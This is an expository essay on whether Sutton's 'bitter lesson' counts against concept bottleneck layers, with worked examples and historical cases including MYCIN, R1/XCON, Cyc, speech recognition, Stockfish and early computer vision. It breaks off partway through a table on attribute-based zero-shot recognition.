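# The bitter lesson as an argument against hand-specified concepts in AI models

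## What is the bitter lesson, and what does a concept layer build into a model?

The bitter lesson is the claim that, in the history of artificial intelligence (AI), general methods that use growing amounts of computation outperform methods built on researchers' own knowledge of the problem in the long run. The name comes from *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Richard Sutton, a computer scientist best known for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward.

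Sutton wrote about performance. Others have since applied his claim to whether it makes sense to build AI models around ideas that a person can read, a question his essay does not raise. In this literature, a concept is a unit of meaning that a person can recognise and name, such as "red wing" or "legal contract". Some researchers give their models a concept layer, in which each unit stands for a named concept and through which they intend every prediction to pass. A person can then check which concepts led to an answer and correct the wrong ones. The objection is that a concept layer repeats the mistake Sutton described, and that capable models will do without one for the same reason.

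### Sutton's claim

Sutton argues from the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. During a single research project, the available computation looks roughly constant, so a researcher who wants better results before the project ends can rely on little besides her knowledge of the domain. Over a slightly longer period, massively more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it do better than the rest.

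Sutton grants that using knowledge and using computation need not conflict, but he thinks they do in practice. This is partly because time spent on one is time not spent on the other, and because researchers become attached to the approach they have invested in. He also gives a technical reason, which is that built-in knowledge tends to complicate a method in ways that make it less suited to exploiting computation. Extending the lesson to new kinds of structure depends on this technical claim, which Sutton states in a single sentence and does not defend at length.

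Sutton draws his evidence from computer chess, computer Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, he finds that researchers build in knowledge, which always helps in the short term. Later the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge can even hold progress back. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach of scaling up search (working through very many possible moves or solutions) or learning (adjusting a system from data or experience). Since Sutton expects hand-built knowledge to help at first, good early results for a knowledge-rich method do not count against his claim. He also gives no date by which such a method must have fallen behind, so the claim is hard to refute quickly.

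Sutton draws two conclusions. The first is that researchers should favour search and learning, the two kinds of method that seem to scale without limit. The second is that they should stop looking for simple ways to think about the contents of minds, such as space, objects, multiple agents and symmetries, because he considers those contents "tremendously, irredeemably complex". Researchers should build in only the methods that can find and capture this complexity. The second conclusion bears most directly on concept layers, since a list of named concepts is a simple account of what a mind might contain.

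Sutton notes, however, that modern vision networks still use convolution (the same small filter applied at every position in an image) and certain kinds of invariance. These are priors, assumptions about the solution that a designer builds into a model before training, and they stayed in use when the older hand-designed features were abandoned. Sutton does not say why some priors last and others don't.

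It is also unclear whose knowledge the lesson excludes. ICLR Blogposts' *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* points out that Sutton objects to researchers building their own knowledge into a system, which leaves a large loophole for human knowledge in the training data. Large language models (LLMs) learn from enormous quantities of text that people wrote. Rogers (2026) quotes a September 2025 podcast in which Sutton called it an interesting question whether LLMs are a case of the bitter lesson, because they use massive computation but also contain a great deal of human knowledge.

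### How a concept bottleneck model works

The best-studied kind of concept layer is the concept bottleneck model, which first predicts named concepts from the input and then predicts the answer from those concepts. The idea is older than the name, but later work usually starts from the version in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020). *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 100 papers on such models, including 2 from 2020 and 50 from 2025.

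Researchers write the design as x → c → y, where x is the raw input, such as the pixels of a photograph, c is a list of k concept values, and y is the answer. A neural network g turns the input into predicted concepts, ĉ = g(x). A second and usually much simpler function f turns the predicted concepts into a predicted answer, ŷ = f(ĉ). The design is called a "bottleneck" because f receives information about the photograph only through ĉ. Koh and colleagues convert an ordinary network into this form by resizing one of its layers to k units, one per concept, and adding a second training objective.

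Each objective is a loss, a number that training reduces. The concept loss measures how far ĉ is from the concept labels people gave the training examples, and the task loss measures how far ŷ is from the correct answer. After training, the model needs no more labels because it predicts the concepts itself.

One of Koh and colleagues' tests used 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no concepts for things like wing colour and beak shape. A smaller example with two species and two concepts shows the mechanism. The male scarlet tanager is red with black wings, and the male summer tanager is red all over. Suppose that for a photograph of a scarlet tanager with glare on its wings, g outputs 0.95 for "red breast" and 0.30 for "black wing", and f computes the score 4 × (black wing) − 2 and converts it to a probability with the standard logistic function. The score is −0.8,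 which gives a probability of 0.31 for "scarlet tanager", so the model misclassifies the bird as a summer tanager.

A birdwatcher who reads the concept values can see where the mistake came from. When she sets "black wing" to 1, the score rises to 2, the probability rises to 0.88, and the answer changes. Koh and colleagues call this a test-time intervention, and it is a large part of why people build these models. A network that goes straight from pixels to species offers no comparable way to correct a mistake.

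The 0.30 in the example is a soft value, meaning that f receives the probability itself. A model with hard values first rounds each probability to 0 or 1, so f would receive 0 for "black wing". Rounding discards the detector's uncertainty, but it also limits how much information a concept value can carry. A list of 112 hard values holds at most 112 bits. Soft values can hold much more, and the model can learn to use small differences between, say, 0.30 and 0.34 to encode something about the species that is unrelated to wings. Leakage is information that passes through a concept's value but isn't described by the concept's name.

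Designers also choose how to train the two halves, and Koh and colleagues compare three ways of doing it.

- In independent training, g learns to predict the concept labels and f learns to predict the species from the true labels. The halves never meet until the model is in use, when f has to work from g's guesses.
- In sequential training, g learns first and f then learns from g's outputs. If g often gives about 0.30 to black wings in glare, f can learn to allow for that.
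- In joint training, both halves learn together by minimising one sum, the task loss plus λ times the concept loss. The task loss now reaches back into g, so the unit named "black wing" can drift towards whatever helps to tell species apart.

The number λ sets the weight of the concept loss in joint training. At λ = 0 the concept labels have no influence, and the model is an ordinary network with a layer of unusual size. As λ grows without limit, joint training approaches sequential training. In the tanager example, with the usual logarithmic losses, the concept loss is about 1.26 and the task loss about 1.17, so at λ = 1 the two count about equally. Koh and colleagues used λ = 0.01 for the birds because it gave the best task accuracy while keeping concept accuracy high. At that setting, the concept loss in the tanager example would make up about 1% of the total loss.

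Usage of "hard" and "soft" varies. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) use "hard" only for models with binary values and independent training, a combination that by their definition rules out leakage. They use "soft" for jointly trained models that pass on probabilities. In *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), the words refer only to what f accepts at test time. The second usage is more convenient because the type of value and the mode of training are separate choices.

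All of these variants assume that once the concept values are known, the rest of the input adds nothing about the answer. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) expresses this with mutual information (I), which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The paper requires I(Y; C) ≈ I(Y; X), so the concepts C must be about as informative about the answer Y as the full input X is. A set of concepts that meets this requirement is a sufficient concept set.

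The two tanager concepts are insufficient for classifying females. Female scarlet and summer tanagers are both yellowish, with neither a red breast nor black wings, so both produce values near (0, 0) and no choice of f can distinguish them. The photograph may well show the summer tanager's larger bill, but the model has no concept for bill size. According to Knab and colleagues, the missing information in such cases either disappears at the bottleneck, which lowers accuracy, or leaks through it, which makes the concept names unreliable.

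### What people fix by hand

Adding "large bill" would repair the tanager model without changing how it recognises wings. This is possible because the design contains separable decisions, each of which people can make by hand or leave to training. People make a decision by hand when they set it before training and the data does not alter it.

The vocabulary is the model's list of concepts, "red breast" and "black wing" in the example. The detector is the procedure (g in the example) that determines whether a concept applies to a given input. The rule computes an answer from the concepts, here 4 × (black wing) − 2. Barbiero and colleagues define a concept as a symbol, such as the word "red", paired with the set of objects it is true of. This definition helps separate the vocabulary from the detector, because choosing the symbols is a different task from working out whether a new object belongs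 in the set. Knab and colleagues make the same distinction, calling the two parts concept semantics and concept grounding, and remark that earlier work had mostly left it implicit.

Systems that all "use human concepts" differ a good deal in how much of this people settle in advance.

| System | Vocabulary | Detector | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert system | Fixed by hand | Fixed by hand | Fixed by hand |
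| Attribute-based vision | Fixed by hand | Learned | Fixed by hand, as a table of classes and attributes |
| Concept bottleneck model | Fixed by hand | Learned, from examples that people labelled | Learned |
| Concept library written by a language model | People require only that concepts have names | Learned, often with labels from another model | Learned |

Expert systems were programs of the 1970s and 1980s that ran on if-then rules taken from specialists. Attribute-based vision systems, from around 2009, learned to detect attributes (named, visible properties that several classes share, such as "striped") and then looked up which animal had that combination. A concept bottleneck model replaces the look-up table with a learned rule. Koh and colleagues similarly note that their method and traditional feature engineering both need people to specify the intermediate features, but a concept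 bottleneck model learns the functions that compute those features, while a feature engineer writes them by hand.

The rows are less distinct in practice. Koh and colleagues found the bird labels noisy and cleaned them by majority vote, so if more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, every crow received the label "black wing". This amounts to a table of species and attributes set by people, though it enters through the training labels rather than the rule.

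The last row of the table covers several newer designs. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) describes image classifiers whose designers ask an LLM which concepts would help to identify each class. A vision-language model, trained on images paired with text, then scores every training image against each concept, and these scores replace human labels. For language models, Guide Labs' *Scaling inherently interpretable language models* includes a component called Atlas that derives concepts from documents, on the grounds that no human-interpretable concept library exists at scale. Such designs still tend to freeze the list before the concept layer starts to learn, so training doesn't improve a poor list, even though no person wrote it. Discover-then-Name instead extracts features from a trained network and names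 them afterwards, which, as Debole and colleagues note, makes it impossible to choose the vocabulary in advance.

### The argument in steps

With these distinctions in place, the case against concept layers looks like this:

1. General methods that use more computation have repeatedly overtaken hand-specified structure.
2. They overtook it because it was hand-specified.
3. A concept layer is hand-specified structure of the same kind.
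4. So in capable models general methods will overtake the concept layer too, or training will bypass it.

Sutton did not make this argument, but others have made versions of it. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* uses the bitter lesson as a reason to expect that the fastest route to more powerful systems will continue to reveal little about how they work. This conclusion is weaker than (4), because it concerns what developers will find quickest, not what legible designs can achieve. Goodfire, a company that uses interpretability tools to steer training, evidently hears the charge of baking in human heuristics often enough to answer it in advance. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* claims that the company is on the "right side of the Bitter Lesson" because it guides what a network learns and does not hard-wire preconceptions into it.

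Premise (1) is a matter of history. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that end-to-end neural networks overtook early concept bottlenecks in accuracy. Premise (2) is harder to establish. Hand-built systems have differed from their successors in many ways at once, including the amount of data and the effort available to improve them, so their repeated failures don't show which difference was responsible. Convolution also makes the premise harder to defend, because it is a hand-specified prior that continued to succeed.

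The table matters for premise (3). A concept bottleneck model fixes only one of the three things an expert system fixes, so a defender can say the resemblance is slight. I think a critic can reasonably answer that the vocabulary is the worst of the three to fix. Better training can improve a learned detector or a learned rule, but it can't add bill size to the tanager model's concepts. The defender's better reply is that the purposes differ. The chess and speech researchers built in knowledge to get better results, whereas Koh and colleagues want a radiologist to be able to ask whether a model's verdict on a knee x-ray depended on a bone spur, and to change the answer if the spur is an artefact.

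Being overtaken and being bypassed are different outcomes. A concept layer is overtaken if models without one become so much more accurate that hardly anyone will give up that accuracy to have one. That depends partly on what users want, since a hospital might knowingly give up some accuracy for a model its doctors can correct. A concept layer is bypassed if it stays in the model but the information that determines the answer reaches the output some other way. This can happen through leakage or through a side channel, an unnamed path beside the concepts that Koh and colleagues suggest adding when the concept set is incomplete. They also note that this direct path from input to answer may carry the same concept implicitly, in which case changing the named value no longer isolates that concept's effect. With a side channel in the tanager model, the birdwatcher could set "black wing" to 1 and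 still get "summer tanager".

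## What happened to systems whose knowledge was written by hand?

The first two steps of the argument are the historical claims that general methods overtook hand-specified structure and that they did so because people had specified it by hand. Expert systems should show this most clearly, since their builders fixed the vocabulary, the detectors and the rules. One of the best documented is MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise doctors on antibiotics. It is an awkward case for the argument because specialists in a blinded test rated its prescriptions slightly higher than those of human experts, yet it was never used on hospital wards.

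### How MYCIN worked

MYCIN's builders wanted to find out whether if-then rules alone could support expert-level medical advice. One of its best-known rules, put into plain English, runs as follows:

> If the patient has a primary bacteraemia (bacteria in the blood with no identified source), the culture came from a normally sterile site, and the organism probably entered through the gut, then there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that the organism is *Bacteroides*.

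A doctor would recognise every term in the rule. The rule is also separate from the program that applies it, so an expert could add or change rules without editing the program.

MYCIN applied its rules by backward chaining, working from a question back to the facts that would settle it. It started with a goal, such as identifying the organism, and used an index to find and try only the rules whose conclusions bore on that goal. To use the *Bacteroides* rule, it had to establish whether the organism had entered through the gut, so this became a new goal with its own list of rules. If the rules couldn't settle a goal, MYCIN asked the doctor. One rule, that a male patient is not pregnant, kept it from asking some pointless questions.

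The 0.7 is a certainty factor. Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984), in *Rule-Based Expert Systems*, collected the MYCIN experiments in one volume, and its last chapter, *Major Lessons from This Work*, explains what the number was supposed to mean. The builders asked medical experts how much more strongly they believed a conclusion h once they knew that the evidence e was true. For evidence in favour, the answer approximates

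(P(h|e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h)),

which is the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes. If a doctor's belief rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the evidence has removed 0.4 of a possible 0.8, and the certainty factor is 0.5.

Suppose the first two conditions of the *Bacteroides* rule are certain and the third, entry through the gut, has a certainty of only 0.8. MYCIN multiplies the lowest of the three certainties by the rule's own factor, giving 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Suppose a second rule, about the organism's shape and staining, supports *Bacteroides* at 0.6. Two positive factors x and y combine as x + y(1 − x), so the second rule removes 60% of the remaining doubt, and the total is 0.56 + 0.6 × 0.44, or about 0.82.

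MYCIN ignored any hypothesis with a certainty of 0.2 or less, which kept consultations short. Two rules for *Streptococcus* at 0.1 each combine to give 0.19, so on their own they would not lead MYCIN to consider it. The formula for combining rules works less well when many weak rules apply at once. Thirteen rules at 0.3 each bring a hypothesis to 0.99, and *Major Lessons* acknowledges that with enough small pieces of evidence, every hypothesis ends up near 0.99.

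### What a doctor could read off

A doctor could type WHY when MYCIN asked her a question, and the program displayed the rule it was trying to apply and the goal that rule served. If MYCIN asked where a culture came from, for example, WHY would display the *Bacteroides* rule and show which of its conditions were already settled. A second WHY displayed the rule that had made the first rule's goal relevant. After a conclusion, she could type HOW to list the rules that had led to it.

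Providing these explanations did not make MYCIN less accurate, because the program built them from the same rules that produced its advice. *Major Lessons* says the explanations were easy to follow because the rules had a simple form and the program used backward chaining.

William Clancey, one of MYCIN's developers, tried to use its rules to teach medical students and found that the rules left out much of the reasoning behind them. His standard example was a rule against giving tetracycline to young children. The drug binds to calcium in developing teeth and stains them permanently, but the rule contained only the patient's age and the prohibition. MYCIN's WHY command could therefore display the rule but not the medical reason for it.

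The rules left out strategy in the same way. An expert who thought one possibility should be checked before another could arrange the rules or their conditions in that order, but no rule recorded her reason. *Major Lessons* also lists seven kinds of knowledge that MYCIN's rules did not distinguish, including chance associations, causes and definitions. The statement that all E. coli are gram-negative rods is a definition, while the link between crowded housing and outbreaks of meningococcal meningitis is a correlation. Both were written as rules, so a reader could not tell from their form which kind of knowledge each one was.

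Even the certainty factors were harder to interpret than they looked. The builders came to think that experts had used a single number to express both how likely an organism was and how dangerous it would be to leave it untreated. A high value for *Streptococcus* could therefore reflect a modest probability and a serious risk. This resembles leakage in a concept bottleneck model, except that here the experts added the extra information themselves.

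### MYCIN against physicians

The best evidence on MYCIN's performance comes from Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult cases of infectious meningitis from a county hospital. For each case the study collected ten prescriptions: MYCIN's, the one the patient actually received, and one each from five Stanford specialists, a research fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student. The seven Stanford physicians and the student worked from the same written summaries as MYCIN. They had no time limit and could use any reference books. The treating doctors had made their choices earlier, in the hospital.

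Eight outside specialists then judged all the prescriptions, in random order and in a standard format. They did not know that one prescriber was a program. Each prescription counted as acceptable if the judge thought it equivalent to his own choice or a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases a majority accepted (of 10) | Cases where a treatable pathogen was missed |
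|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Five Stanford specialists (range) | 42.5–62.5% | 3–5 | 0–1 |
| Research fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Doctors who treated the patients | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN received 52 acceptable ratings and the best specialist received 50, a difference too small to show that MYCIN was better. The study's significance test rejects the hypothesis that all ten prescribers were equally good, but the student's and the resident's low scores could account for that. MYCIN tied with the doctors who had treated the patients on the number of cases in which a majority of raters accepted the prescription. Those doctors often prescribed several broad antibiotics at once, while MYCIN was more selective. The results suggest that MYCIN performed at the level of specialists on a narrow task, in a sample of ten cases.

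Yu and colleagues attribute part of this to the knowledge base being up to date. In one case, the recommended drug combination had appeared only in recent issues of specialty journals, but someone had already added it to the knowledge base. Writing knowledge by hand helped here because a single new article could change the advice at once, while a system that learned from past cases would have had to wait for examples.

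The test did leave out a hard part of the job, because MYCIN's rules started from concepts that a human had already detected. People observed the signs in patients and under the microscope, described them in MYCIN's terms and supplied the summaries. A concept layer in an image classifier has to detect concepts from pixels by itself, and MYCIN's score doesn't measure that step.

The project ended before the evaluation was published. The team had planned to try MYCIN on hospital wards, but according to *Major Lessons* they never did, and they retired the infectious-disease knowledge base in 1978. The chapter attributes this to unexpected lessons about introducing such a program into clinical work. Yu and colleagues list acceptability to doctors, effects on patient care, cost and legal implications as open questions. Doctors also had the practical irritation of being unable to interrupt to volunteer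 a fact, even when they could see that the current line of questions was pointless.

The bitter lesson doesn't explain any of this. No learned system had outperformed MYCIN by 1978, and MYCIN's advice was good. Legibility can hardly have been the problem either, since the builders had included explanations partly to make doctors comfortable with the system.

*Major Lessons* describes a weakness that bears directly on concept layers. An inadequate set of concepts was harder to repair than faulty rules or imprecise numbers. Redundant rules could compensate for a few missing or mistaken ones, and an expert's choice between 0.7 and 0.8 didn't affect the results much. The chapter compares the problem to asking a chemist who describes molecules as balls and sticks about electron densities, which more rules in the same vocabulary can't explain. The builders add that they would be slow to discover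 this kind of fault because they were always tempted to write more rules before reconsidering the framework. They recommend the approach for problems with a bounded vocabulary, but few of the tasks people now give to large models are like that.

### R1 and the cost of upkeep

R1, later renamed XCON, went into daily use at Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer manufacturer that let buyers choose their own components, so most orders were one of a kind. R1 took an order, added any missing parts and drew diagrams showing where the 90 or so components should go. In *The Formative Years* (1981), John McDermott describes building it at Carnegie Mellon University after Digital's own attempts with conventional programs had failed.

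R1's rules look much like MYCIN's but have no certainty factors. One applies when the program is placing modules in a cabinet and the next module is a certain kind of terminal interface. If a suitable rack has enough free slots and the module has no panel space yet, the program next checks for panel space. R1 worked forwards from the order, and at each step it applied a rule whose conditions matched the partly finished configuration. It rarely needed to search, because the rules contained enough knowledge to pick a correct next step.

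The rule counts below come from *R1 And Beyond* (1984) by Stephen Polit, who worked at Digital; *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (1987) by Soloway, Bachant and Jensen; and McDermott's account.

| Date | Number of rules | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Prototype for simple orders |
| September 1979 | 750 | Version for formal testing |
| June 1980 | 500 | After a complete rewrite |
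| December 1980 | 850 | In use at all of Digital's US assembly plants |
| About 1984 | 2,500 | All VAX-11 computers made in the US |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Shortly before its planned replacement |

The first jump surprised McDermott. The prototype already configured simple systems correctly, but it contained only a third of the knowledge it needed, and he had guessed about half. Special situations took twice as many rules as the basic task, and the experts could usually identify a missing rule only after seeing R1 make a mistake. For two subtasks, they wrongly swore that they had told him everything.

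In late 1979 six experts checked R1's output on 50 recent orders, spending about an hour on most of them. They found 12 mistakes, nearly all in finer detail than human configurers worked out, and recommended regular use. People at Digital expected R1 to get at least 90% of orders right before long. Between May and December 1980, however, staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. McDermott sorts the causes into five roughly equal groups, two of which (typing errors in the input and confusion by the person reporting) did not come from R1. So roughly a quarter of orders had a real error in the rules or the component data. His explanation is that R1 had processed only a tiny fraction of possible orders.

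R1 was brittle in a familiar way. It did well on the situations its developers had thought of, but a person had to notice each of the others. Learned systems also fail on rare inputs, but R1 differed in how it was repaired, since it improved only when someone diagnosed a failure and wrote a rule.

Digital's R1 system needed constant maintenance. The maintenance group had 12 people in its first year, and new programmers took about three months to become proficient in the rule language. Digital later set up a fourteen-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thinks maintenance was probably the system's largest cost. Soloway and colleagues report that by 1987 about half of the 6,200 rules changed every year, or roughly a dozen every working day. Wright (1993) names the effort of keeping the rules consistent and up to date as R1's most serious drawback.

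The savings evidently justified the effort. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* put them at $25 million a year, though that is a news magazine's figure, not a published account of costs and benefits.

R1 also shows that individually readable rules can be hard to understand together. After a year of additions, McDermott found redundant rules and roundabout ways of doing easy things. The 1980 rewrite cut the number of rules by a third while adding some capabilities. He concluded that adding knowledge bit by bit tends to produce a convoluted system that is harder to understand. Seven years later, Soloway and colleagues found that R1 performed satisfactorily but was increasingly difficult to change.

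Upkeep was R1's main problem, and entering knowledge by hand made it laborious. Digital responded by writing a successor in RIME, a new rule language designed for easier maintenance, so R1 can hardly be said to have lost to a general method. Much of the work came from a constantly changing product line, and a learned system would also have had difficulty with components that no customer had yet ordered. A concept bottleneck model avoids some of this work because training produces its detectors and its rule, but its designers would still have to revise its vocabulary whenever something new needed a name.

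### Cyc

Each expert system covered one narrow subject and lacked the ordinary knowledge that people use in any subject. Douglas Lenat began the Cyc project in 1984 to supply that knowledge. He and his colleagues spent decades writing common-sense facts and rules in a formal language based on logic. One example is that a person can't be in two places at once. They hoped that with enough of these facts and rules, the program could read and learn the rest for itself.

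Cyc grew to millions of assertions and found some commercial and government users, but it did not become the general reasoner that Lenat had in mind. Systems that handle everyday language across all subjects came instead from training neural networks on text. Cyc therefore fits Sutton's pattern better than MYCIN or R1 does, because a general method succeeded at something close to Cyc's original goal.

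The most likely reason Cyc fell behind language models is that common sense has more special cases than basic ones. R1 had the same problem on a smaller scale, but a product catalogue limited the number of cases. Text contains a great many of the special cases in common sense, and a network can learn from it without anyone deciding how to write each one down. The comparison is far from controlled, since language models also had vastly more data, computation and money. It also gives no reason to think that Cyc would have done better if its entries had been harder to read.

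### Speech recognition

A speech recogniser receives raw sound, without a doctor or a sales clerk to turn it into concepts first. The same word sounds different when another person says it, or when the same person repeats it. In the 1970s, researchers built knowledge-based systems that used what they knew about words, phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language) and the vocal tract to work out which words had been spoken. Several of these systems competed in a research programme funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency.

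Their rivals used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a sequence of hidden states. Each state has certain probabilities of producing particular sounds and of passing to the next state. Training estimates these probabilities from recordings. To recognise an utterance, the program searches for the sequence of states that best accounts for the sound. Nobody has to write down how an "s" before a "t" differs from other kinds of "s" if the recordings contain enough examples.

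The history of speech recognition is somewhat more mixed than Sutton's account, in which statistics plainly beat knowledge and deep learning followed with even less knowledge and even more computation. Harpy, the most successful system in the DARPA programme, compiled hand-written knowledge of grammar and pronunciation into a single network and searched it efficiently. Even after hidden Markov models became dominant in the 1980s, most large systems used hand-written pronunciation dictionaries that represented each word as a string of phonemes.

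In speech recognition, statistical systems first replaced the hand-written detectors. For decades they kept a hand-specified vocabulary of phonemes, with learned detectors underneath it. This arrangement is similar to a concept bottleneck model, so it matters more for a concept layer than the overall result does. Researchers did not build networks that go directly from sound to letters, without phonemes, until the 2010s. A prediction in 1985 that named phonemes would soon disappear from speech recognition would have been about thirty years early.

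In speech recognition, handwritten descriptions of how sounds vary lost out in the 1970s and 1980s. People can easily recognise a phoneme without being able to state the rule they use. The phoneme names remained in use, so this early history is strong evidence against writing rules by hand to detect concepts, but only weak evidence against naming the concepts.

### Chess

Sutton's first example is chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and Sutton describes the result as a victory for massive search over attempts to use human understanding of the game.

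The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen objects that Deep Blue contained a great deal of human understanding of chess. It examined up to about 200 million positions per second and judged each one using roughly 8,000 features. Many of these encoded expert knowledge, and some came from experts' analysis of games that Deep Blue's predecessors had lost. One feature concerned a rook whose path was blocked by a pawn of its own colour. If the pawn might be able to clear the way by capturing an enemy pawn, Deep Blue gave the rook about half the value of an open path. Its developers considered this feature critical in the second game of the match. Nielsen concludes that Deep Blue was a hybrid of search and expert knowledge.

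He accepts that later systems support Sutton. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, given the rules but no hand-designed features. But he complains that Sutton's "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred, which doesn't help anyone choose a method now. He guesses, while admitting he has no evidence, that Deep Blue would have trounced an AlphaZero-style program built in 1997.

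Nielsen also questions which cases get into the record. People write operating systems and pocket calculators by hand, and nobody expects a trained network to replace them soon. If these don't count as AI, then "AI" may have come to mean the problems on which hand-written methods struggle, and a history of AI will show those methods losing. R1 fits his point quite well, because configuring a computer from a catalogue looked like an AI problem in 1978 but now seems a job for ordinary business software.

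Deep Blue's opponent was a person, so its victory can't show how much its hand-written features helped. The open-source chess program Stockfish comes closer to an experiment. Like Deep Blue, it searches through possible moves and scores the positions it reaches. For years it computed that score from terms its developers had written and named, such as material, mobility, king safety and passed pawns (pawns that no enemy pawn can stop). Users could request a breakdown of how much each term contributed for each side.

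In 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network that computes the score from the placement of the pieces, and kept the search. The network was slower than the hand-written terms, so the program examined fewer positions in the same time, but it played considerably stronger chess. For a while Stockfish still used the hand-written evaluation in very one-sided positions, where precision mattered less than speed. The developers later removed it, and since version 16.1, released in February 2024, the network has done all of the evaluation.

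Most of the explanations that fit the other cases don't apply here. Volunteers had spent years adjusting the hand-written evaluation and testing each change over thousands of games, so it was not neglected. It was part of one of the strongest chess programs in the world, so it wasn't brittle. The rules of chess didn't change, so upkeep was not the problem. The program is also free, which makes market pressure an unlikely explanation.

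Two differences remain. The network could use distinctions that nobody had named, and it could combine them in ways that the hand-written formula did not allow. Stockfish's switch to the network changed both at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. Training a network on only the old named terms, and letting it combine them freely, would help to separate the two effects. The first networks learned from scores that Stockfish had produced by searching with its hand-written evaluation, so the old chess knowledge helped to train the networks that replaced it.

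Of all these cases, Stockfish gives the best reason to suspect that legibility itself hurts performance. Chess players had something like a concept layer, with named terms they could inspect, and the developers dropped it because a version without named terms won more games. But the developers judged versions by playing strength, so the old breakdown's usefulness to readers didn't count in its favor.

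## What happened to hand-designed features and named attributes in computer vision?

Stockfish's old evaluation terms were both hand-written and easy to read, so we can't tell from their removal which property held the engine back. In computer vision, the two properties occurred separately. For about a decade, most systems used features that people had designed but could not easily interpret, while a smaller group of researchers worked with named attributes.

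### From pixels to gradient histograms

The best-known hand-designed features are SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform), which David Lowe introduced in 1999, and HOG (histograms of oriented gradients), which Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs introduced in 2005. Both describe part of an image by the directions in which its brightness changes. Their designers reasoned that brighter lighting changes every pixel but leaves an object's outline in roughly the same place.

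Suppose a pixel's left and right neighbours have brightness 50 and 80, and the neighbours above and below it have 60 and 100. The differences are 30 and 40, so the gradient has strength 50 (by Pythagoras) and a direction of about 53°. HOG divides the image into cells of 8 × 8 pixels and gives each cell nine bins, one for every 20° between 0° and 180°. It splits the pixel's strength between the two bins nearest its direction, adding about 42 to the bin centred on 50° and 8 to the bin centred on 70°. After all 64 pixels have been added, the cell is described by nine numbers. HOG then groups the cells into overlapping 2 × 2 blocks and rescales each block, which reduces the effect of shadows. A window of 64 × 128 pixels, the size Dalal and Triggs used to find pedestrians, becomes a list of 3,780 numbers.

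SIFT counts gradients in a similar way but first picks out distinctive points in the image. For each point, it rotates the surrounding patch to match the patch's dominant gradient direction, divides it into a 4 × 4 grid and counts gradients in eight directions in each square, which gives 128 numbers. Those numbers change little if the object rotates or moves further from the camera.

In a typical system, a learned classifier took these numbers as input. People had specified every step before the classifier, but the features were not concepts in the sense used here, because a person can explain how HOG computed the 1,700th number for a photograph but not what a high value there means.

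The turning point was the 2012 ImageNet competition, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories after training on 1.2 million labelled examples. An answer counted as correct if the true category was among the program's five best guesses. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered AlexNet, a convolutional network that learned its features from raw pixels in about six days on two graphics cards. Its error rate was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the best rival, which combined classifiers built on SIFT and other hand-designed features.

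Extra training data explains little of the gap. The winning entry averaged seven networks, two of which had trained on additional images, but averaging only the five trained on just the competition's images still gave an error rate of 16.4%. With the same training images, learned features performed much better than hand-designed ones. Many of the filters AlexNet learned in its first layer were edge detectors, so the designers of SIFT and HOG had been right to start with edges.

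Sutton lists SIFT among the methods that researchers have discarded. That is true of object recognition, but SIFT is still used to match points between photographs of the same scene. The 2012 ImageNet result is weak evidence against concept layers, however, because neither side's features had names. The competition tested whether people should write detectors by hand, not how making a model's intermediate values readable affects its performance.

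### Attributes for animals nobody had photographed

Attributes are a much closer ancestor of concept layers. In *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009) wanted to recognise kinds of object for which they had no training images. They argued that this is normal, because there are tens of thousands of object classes and only a few have image collections. A child who has never seen a zebra can pick one out after hearing that it looks like a horse with stripes, and they wanted a program to use descriptions in the same way.

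The Animals with Attributes dataset contained over 30,000 photographs of 50 animals. Its descriptions of the animals came from an existing psychological table of how strongly people associate 85 attributes with various animals. The main method, direct attribute prediction, was trained on 40 of the animals and tested on the other ten, which included the leopard, the hippopotamus, the rat and the Persian cat.

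1. Convert the table to yes-or-no values, so that each animal has a list of 85 ones and zeros.
2. Train one detector per attribute on photographs of the 40 training animals. The labels come from the table, so every photograph of a zebra counts as "striped", even if the stripes are out of view.
3. Run all 85 detectors on a new photograph x, to get a probability for each attribute.
4. Score each unseen animal z by how well these probabilities fit its row of the table, and choose the highest score.

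If a_m^z is the table's value of attribute m for animal z, the score is

score(z) = ∏ₘ p(a_m^z | x) / p(a_m^z).

The numerator is the detector's probability that the attribute has the value the table gives for that animal. The denominator is how common that value is among the training animals, so matching a rare value counts for more than matching a common one.

For example, suppose 30% of the training animals are spotted, 20% are aquatic and 60% are furry. Suppose also that the attribute detectors output 0.7 for "spotted", 0.2 for "aquatic" and 0.9 for "furry" when given a photograph of a leopard.

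| Unseen animal | Spotted, aquatic, furry | Detector probabilities | Base rates | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
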